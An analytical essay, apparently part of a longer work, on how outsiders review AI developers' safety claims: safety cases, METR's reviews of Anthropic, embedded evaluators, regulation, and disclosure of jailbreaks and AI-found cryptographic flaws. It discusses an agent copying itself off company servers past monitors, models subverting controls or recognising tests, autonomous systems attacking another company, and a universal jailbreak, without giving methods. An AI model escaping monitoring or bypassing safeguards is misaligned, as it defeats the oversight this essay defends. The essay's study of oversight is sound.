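Some safety claims are about how a company works, and red-teaming its finished product cannot test them. In 2026, autonomous systems that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of a model that its staff use, which a tester cannot find out by sending prompts from outside.

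In this kind of review, the developer writes an argument, usually a safety case, and reviewers look for flaws in it. A safety case argues, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. British regulators began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

### How a reviewer attacks a safety case

Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent work unattended on its servers. A very short safety case might read:

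- *Claim:* the agent is very unlikely to copy itself to a computer outside the company.
- *Sub-claim 1:* it cannot get through the network controls. *Evidence:* it failed in all 300 attempts in a test.
- *Sub-claim 2:* if it tried, staff would notice in time to stop it. *Evidence:* staff staged 100 attempts, and a monitoring program flagged 97.
- *Assumptions:* the agent did its best in the test, and the monitoring program covers every server on which the agent runs.

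A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein sort them into three kinds in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015). A log showing that the agent had once reached an outside computer would *rebut* the claim. If the people who built the monitoring program also staged the 100 attempts, that would *undermine* the evidence, since they may have staged only attempts they expected it to catch. If one research team ran the agent on unmonitored servers, that would *undercut* the reasoning, because the 97% figure would still be correct but would not apply to those servers.

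Real safety arguments also fail in the third way. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse that went unnoticed for eleven months. A classifier cannot stop requests that never pass through it, even if it performs well in tests.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably touched a hot air duct, and for decades the design had placed fuel dangerously close to the duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, considered the safety case the best opportunity to find the flaw.

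*The Nimrod Review* (2009) blamed failures in the Nimrod aircraft's safety case on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those preparing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified without telling its customer, the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, approved the work although its representatives had not read BAE's reports.

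Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thought the method itself makes this mistake more likely. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also complained that there was hardly any data on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

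Defenders of safety cases have mostly accepted the first point and changed the method. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the documents but make them much shorter and call them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, ask the people who write a safety case to search vigorously for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and to record each one and its answer. Others reply that engineers who follow a fixed standard also rely on an argument, but an unwritten one. Michael Holloway of NASA had to reconstruct the argument behind the main standard for airliner software before anyone could examine it.

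Writing the argument down makes it easier to attack. But Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy leaves much of the search for doubts to the developer, who can record only those that occur to them, just as Babbage could test his cipher only against attacks he had thought of. An outside reviewer has to look for the rest. Leveson's complaint about the lack of data is harder to answer, and it applies equally to the newer safety cases for AI.

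### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed several of these reports in 2026. One danger the reports cover is that AI models could automate research, including research on AI. In February, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model.

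In May METR (2026) found that this survey provided little evidence either way. Too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that models would speed up AI research considerably before they could do all of it. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

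Flaws in a safety argument matter even when its conclusion is right, because a developer who relies on the same kind of survey for a stronger model could get the same reassuring answer after it has stopped being true. METR (2026) noted in an updated review that its verdict did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6. METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised argument so readers could see what the developer changed in response to criticism, as it had done in March for an Anthropic report on sabotage (METR, 2026).

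Anthropic's next report, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Its table of contents shows that the company has adopted much of the form of a safety case. The section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, has eight numbered claims, two of them divided into four sub-claims each. One claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a model could cause harm. The section also lists possible defeaters, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. It includes a review by Claude, but that review is not independent because the argument concerns Claude's own safety.

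Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low but, according to ai.rud.is, seemed less confident in that rating because the models had reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was now writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products. Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

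METR could read the private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its estimate, but a reader could just as well have taken it to mean 1.3.

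The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### The pace of AI research and the missing evidence

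On the same day, METR published its own measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and analysed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

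The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" is therefore consistent with METR's central figures, though these are far too uncertain to confirm it.

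Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

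Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A few months earlier, METR had been able to publish far more in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

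Anthropic's reason is serious, since a warning that AI research is speeding up should not help competitors speed it up further. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence, which would let someone besides METR examine it without necessarily making it public.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This limited what METR could learn more than the redactions did, because METR saw the evidence that was redacted for the public, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what the cancelled check would have found.

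### What makes a reviewer independent

A developer can influence a review without asking for a particular verdict, by choosing a sympathetic reviewer, paying for the work, limiting what the reviewer sees, editing the text or preventing publication. These terms can vary a lot even between the same two organisations, as they did in METR's 2026 agreements with Anthropic.

In September, METR (2026) reviewed the model Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In another review, METR's staff assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report and saw only the internal version of that report. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section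 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A developer's power to veto publication weakens a review even if the developer never uses it. Reviewers who know that a harsh review might never appear have a reason to soften it. Readers also cannot know how many reviews a developer has suppressed, so the published ones may be just the favourable ones.

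METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment apart from free use of its models, but there were other threats to its independence. It still needs Anthropic's cooperation for the next assessment, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

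In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw if the legal standard for accountants applied to them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

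Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a government bank examiner, because Anthropic can end its agreement with METR, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. The charge of partiality is less convincing, because METR publicly faulted Anthropic's reasoning in both May and November. But METR did not dispute Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low either time, so its willingness to oppose a release is still untested. After a 2025 pilot, METR conceded that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

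### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Evaluators must hold no equity in Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) confirms that the company has no veto over METR's reports.

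OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Some terms differ between the assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six from Apollo Research for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | An agreed scope for each assessor; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
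| Pay | None for the November assessment | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
| Unreleased models | METR used internal benchmark scores in its November assessment | Transluce can test at least one but cannot publish the results |

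EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the team sizes. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR.

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's and that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". If an employee who is not on the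 approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. The rule could prevent Apollo from publishing a rumour as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the most useful kind of warning, one from an employee who has noticed a gap in the safety case. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

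The OpenAI terms are good in two respects. First, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep the evidence from all of their overseers. Second, Apollo has four definite claims to challenge: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use (which a single incident could refute), and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

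Goodfire's role is less like a review. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the job to contract work.

### The charge of security theatre

Even an independent evaluator may lack a reliable method. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report (Huo, 2026), describes doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of the field. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. METR's estimates, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, support her point. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. Developers could at least measure how good their reviewers are by planting errors in a draft risk report, as the *BMJ* did with its test papers.

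Feffer and colleagues compared six AI red-teaming exercises and found little common method. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theatre", a phrase Schneier popularised for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

The charge that these reviews are theatre is fair when no result could change what the developer does. QinetiQ approved reports it had not read, so its approval gave the Ministry of Defence no information. METR's reviews were clearly better, since they found specific errors and METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report. But revising a document is a small consequence. The charge would be weaker if developers committed in advance to delay a release whenever reviewers rejected the safety case.

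### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce large-scale risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Either the developer's own staff or outside testers can do this testing. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that these powers had taken effect that month, along with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

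The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further, but signing it is voluntary. A signatory must explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. In effect, this is a safety case with a list of defeaters. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. Developers might find the second exception easy to use while there are so few evaluators.

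No US federal law requires outsiders to test AI models. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law's value will depend heavily on what auditors must examine, because an auditor who checks whether a company followed its safety framework may never attack a model.

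In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer compared three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, with the authority that Gyges says METR lacks. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have less to judge a developer's argument against.

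Anthropic had been circulating a weaker bill of its own, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. An evaluator's doubts about a safety case would rarely meet that test, because a safety case can be flawed even when no catastrophe is imminent.

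## Disclosing what the attackers found

A red team's result can support a public claim only if outsiders can check it. Another cryptographer could confirm the attack on HAWK within hours because Anthropic had published it. If the company had only announced that HAWK was weak, everyone else would have had to trust it, as they do when a developer announces that its product survived a secret test.

Publication did no harm in that case, because nobody was using HAWK yet. Most red teams attack systems that people already depend on, and criminals can use a full description of a successful attack to repeat it. Security specialists have therefore argued for decades about who should learn of a flaw and when.

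### Silence, publication or a deadline

Under non-disclosure, the finder tells nobody, or tells only the system's owner and promises to stay silent. The best case for this is Rescorla's argument that fixing a flaw prevents few attacks if nobody else is likely to find it. But silence leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw, and an owner who knows it will stay secret has little reason to pay to fix it.

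Governments sometimes keep flaws secret so that their spies can use them. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about the bug for at least two years and had used it. The agency denied this. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal the flaws it finds. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) calls the process tilted toward secrecy and doubts that it applies to attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

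Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once. Users can protect themselves immediately, and the owner cannot put off the repair. But criminals also read the report and may be able to use it before the repair is ready. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave mention an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's software. They present the case as a warning to companies that threaten researchers or break promises to them.

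Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after an agreed time. The owner has a chance to repair the flaw but knows the public will eventually hear about it. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has acted as a go-between. It takes in reports, contacts every affected company and publishes advisories, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

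The best-known disclosure deadlines come from CERT/CC and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead sets deadlines for manufacturers to warn the authorities.

| | Ordinary flaw | Flaw that attackers are already using |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Publishes 45 days after the first report, repaired or not | May publish sooner |
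| Project Zero | Gives the owner 90 days. If the repair comes in time, it publishes the details 30 days later | Gives the owner 7 days |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No duty to report to the authorities | The manufacturer sends a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a repair becoming available |

CERT/CC may make exceptions, for instance when a repair requires changing an established standard. Project Zero adopted its extra 30 days in 2021 to give users time to install a repair before attackers can study the details. In July 2025 it also began announcing the company, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. Users learn that a repair is due, and outsiders can see whether the company met its deadline.

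The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. The Act helps governments respond to attacks that have begun, but it doesn't require a company to tell anyone about an unexploited flaw reported by a researcher. For those flaws, the main pressure on the company is still the researcher's own deadline for publishing.

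### From discovery to publication in two weeks

The process worked for Anthropic's lattice results in November 2026. An internal research version of Claude had found the quantum attack related to NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. On 16 November, Anthropic privately sent the results to several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). It also told the US government before publication. The cryptographers used AI models to improve the attack and to estimate the resources it would need against the real standards. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers and CIRG published its assessment.

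Readers needed the assessment because the result was easy to misunderstand. The result concerns how quickly the work of an attack grows with one dimension of the lattice, *n*. Suppose two attacks each take 2⁶⁴ steps when *n* is 256. If the first attack's work grows exponentially, it takes 2¹²⁸ steps when *n* is 512 and 2²⁵⁶ when *n* is 1,024. If the second's grows like *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, roughly the kind of growth Anthropic proved, it takes only 2⁸¹ and then 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so designers who relied on a larger *n* for safety would get much less than they expected.

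But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components of that size. At that size, the actual attack needs far more steps than the earlier ones. CIRG therefore still recommended the standards, but advised users to choose the highest security level they could support and combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.

Martin (2026) writes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers contained results that support the security of lattice-based encryption. Anthropic also published its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so nobody has to trust the company or its model about the reasoning.

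Word leaked even during this short embargo. One cryptographer posted that he had seen a "very significant" result. He added that it did not concern RSA, but other people claimed that RSA was broken. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that, two days before publication, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told customers it knew of no specific, immediate threat. Publication ended most of the uncertainty about the lattice results. Anthropic could publish so soon because the attack required far too much computation to be practical and nobody had to repair anything first.

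### More reports than repairs

Deadlines work only if owners can repair flaws about as fast as other people report them, and AI has made reports outpace repairs. By VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed only 217 of the AI-found flaws on Anthropic's public list, about 4%, leaving 4,866 unrepaired. Some of the reports must have been recent, so the share will probably rise. But many maintainers of free software are volunteers, and they have no more time for repairs now that a model can find flaws overnight.

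If Anthropic published every unrepaired flaw after 45 or 90 days, it would give attackers thousands of leads at once. Waiting for every repair would remove the deadline that pushes maintainers to act, and attackers with similar models could find the same flaws in the meantime.

Attackers may never exploit most of the flaws. Clubic reported VulnCheck's finding that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, they would exploit only about 68 of the 4,866, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so maintainers can't safely leave the rest for later. The total number of recorded flaws also more than doubled in 2026, so at a constant share, the number exploited more than doubled too. The share could also rise if AI makes attacks easier to write.

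The finder is better placed than the maintainer to reduce the backlog. Someone whose model can find thousands of flaws can also use it to remove duplicate reports, rank the rest by danger, and draft a repair and a test for each. Someone who knows the software still has to check each repair, but that usually takes less time than writing one from a bare description.

### Where to report a jailbreak

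Someone who jailbreaks an AI model often has no established way to report it, whereas a researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser can choose between several. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers with a definite way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be accepted into them and work under a confidentiality agreement.

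Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing anything, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. It created the channel after the government suspended Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the cyber risk is not obviously smaller.

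Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Google directed users to buttons inside its products that let them mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI offered an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

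### What the confidentiality agreements cover

OpenAI's bounty agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones". These terms have no end date, whereas an ordinary embargo expires after a few months.

The agreements may also stop a researcher from warning other developers, even though a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the terms unclear on this point. They also quote Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some people do refuse, including a Hacker News user who wrote that OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 was well within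 their interests but that the agreement was too much to ask.

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, is reportedly teaching its members to jailbreak models so that they can plan attacks and design explosives. A published jailbreak would help them until the developer blocked it, and perhaps afterwards, since attackers often get past a fix by varying the method. A correct recipe for a weapon, once published, would stay dangerous no matter how many filters the developer added.

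Google leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme for a different reason. It argues that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a programme built around quick repairs does not suit them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They are right that a quick repair is often possible, though an adaptive attacker may still get past it. In any case, a developer can't begin the long-term work without the reports.

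Other motives have less to do with public safety. A developer that boasts of surviving outside tests will be reluctant to confirm a universal jailbreak. Ignoring an email also creates less of a record than answering it in detail, and legal scholars have warned since 2024 that companies may avoid documenting risks because people harmed by a model could later use the documents to prove negligence.

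Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements keep harmful outputs and complete prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. This would keep the dangerous material private while letting the public know that someone had broken the model and how long the fix took. A developer that objects to publishing those facts is more concerned with protecting its reputation than its users.

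### Protection for researchers and a shared route

Researchers who look for jailbreaks usually break a developer's rules, because usage policies forbid attempts to obtain harmful answers. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, add that terms of service may also ban "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and that broad readings of these terms can deter people from looking for flaws. They summarise a 2025 proposal they wrote with 32 colleagues in computing, law and other fields. Under it, developers would offer a safe harbour by promising not to take legal action against anyone who does research in good faith and follows the developer's published rules.

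A safe harbour of this kind would remove the most direct threat, but one company's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies. The company can keep its promise and still close the researcher's account. Developers that exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes may also deny jailbreak research the protection those programmes offer.

The same proposal includes a standard flaw report. The researcher names the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and states which of the developer's policies the output violates. For bad answers, the report should also estimate how often relevant prompts produce them. Otherwise, a developer that tries the prompt once and gets a refusal might dismiss a report of a failure that happens one time in 20.

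Longpre and Appel want a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive flaw reports and pass them to everyone affected. A single flaw may affect the company that trained the model, the website that distributes it, and hundreds of businesses that have built the model into their products, often without telling the public. An individual researcher has no practical way to find them all.

Part of this system now exists. In July 2026, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, open-source software that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it as an early step, but participation is voluntary, so developers can ignore the reports they receive.

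CERT/CC also has less power over AI developers than over software companies. It can usually persuade a software company to act because it will publish the flaw after 45 days. It could never responsibly publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, and developers know this. It could instead follow Project Zero's example and announce that a serious report exists, which model it concerns and how long the developer has had it. Attackers would learn little from this, since experienced ones already assume jailbreaks exist, and it would embarrass a developer that did nothing.

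### The encryption weaknesses that companies withheld

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies supported faster migration, and that the NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affected.

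On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian pointed out that this statement seemed to refer to the published lattice papers and did not address the private findings.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The companies also said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

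| Question | What the official statements reveal |
|---|---|
| What kind of weakness is it? | A weakness in the underlying mathematics, which has always existed |
| What is safe from it? | NIST's post-quantum standards |
| When did the companies find it? | In "recent months"; they are withholding exact dates |
| Which algorithms and key sizes does it affect? | Not stated |
| Does an attacker need a quantum computer? | Not stated |
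| What would an attack cost, and has anyone carried one out? | Not stated |

Because the post-quantum standards are unaffected, outsiders soon suspected the older public-key methods, mainly RSA and elliptic curves. The NSA had also published a list of encryption methods for its contractors to remove, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agency did not describe them as broken and that it accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's choices that an ordinary computer might be able to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do.

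According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), the New York Times had reported by 7 December, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. None of the official statements confirms this. But the agencies could hardly give useful advice without giving clues about the flaw, because any list of what to replace first suggests what is weakest.

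### Was the secrecy justified?

The case for secrecy is stronger here than for almost any software flaw, because replacing the encryption in banks, phones, satellites and factory equipment takes years, while a company can repair a browser in days. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027. A 45-day or 90-day disclosure deadline would expire long before most users could protect themselves, which is presumably why CERT/CC makes an exception for flaws in standards.

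Secrecy also has drawbacks. A company that doesn't know whether the problem lies in RSA or elliptic curves can't tell which systems to replace first. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency. Soghoian fears that companies will panic and rush a change they should plan and test, causing important systems to fail.

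People also have to decide today what to send over encrypted connections. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A later migration will not protect messages already recorded.

The method may not stay secret for long. If the New York Times is right, a second company reached much the same result about a month after the first, and Rescorla's case for silence fails when rediscovery is that quick. OpenAI has models about as capable as Anthropic's, which most attackers lack, and it may have learned from rumours where to look. But those rumours were widespread by December, and both companies acknowledged that American companies are not the only ones doing this research. Withholding the method probably gives defenders some extra months, which is worthwhile if they use the time to migrate, but it can't protect a migration that continues until 2035.

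### Judging a break that outsiders cannot see

The public has some evidence that the weaknesses are real. Two competing companies and several federal agencies agree that they are, and the companies are spending money to replace their own encryption years early. This is stronger evidence than a press release, although a company that merely expected its encryption to be broken soon might also replace it early. Neither the agreement nor the spending shows how serious the weaknesses are.

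Trusted intermediaries can help by examining the secret and publishing only a verdict. CIRG did this well for the lattice papers, but readers could check its verdict because the papers appeared the same day. If a finding stayed secret, readers would have to rely entirely on the verdict. When the group appeared in late November, it listed 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Otto, it did not explain on its website how it chose what to review, how it would publish its conclusions or whether it had any formal authority. Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, announced the group but stressed that it was independent of the company.

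As Soghoian understands it, experts who know about the withheld findings have promised secrecy, and they could lose access to further information if they speak. METR faces a similar difficulty when it criticises Anthropic's redactions. An intermediary would be more credible if its agreement guaranteed in advance that it could publish its verdict, even an unwelcome one. It could report which family of algorithms is affected, roughly what an attack costs, and whether anyone has carried one out. Having members from several countries would also add credibility, since users outside the United States may not want to rely on American companies and the NSA.

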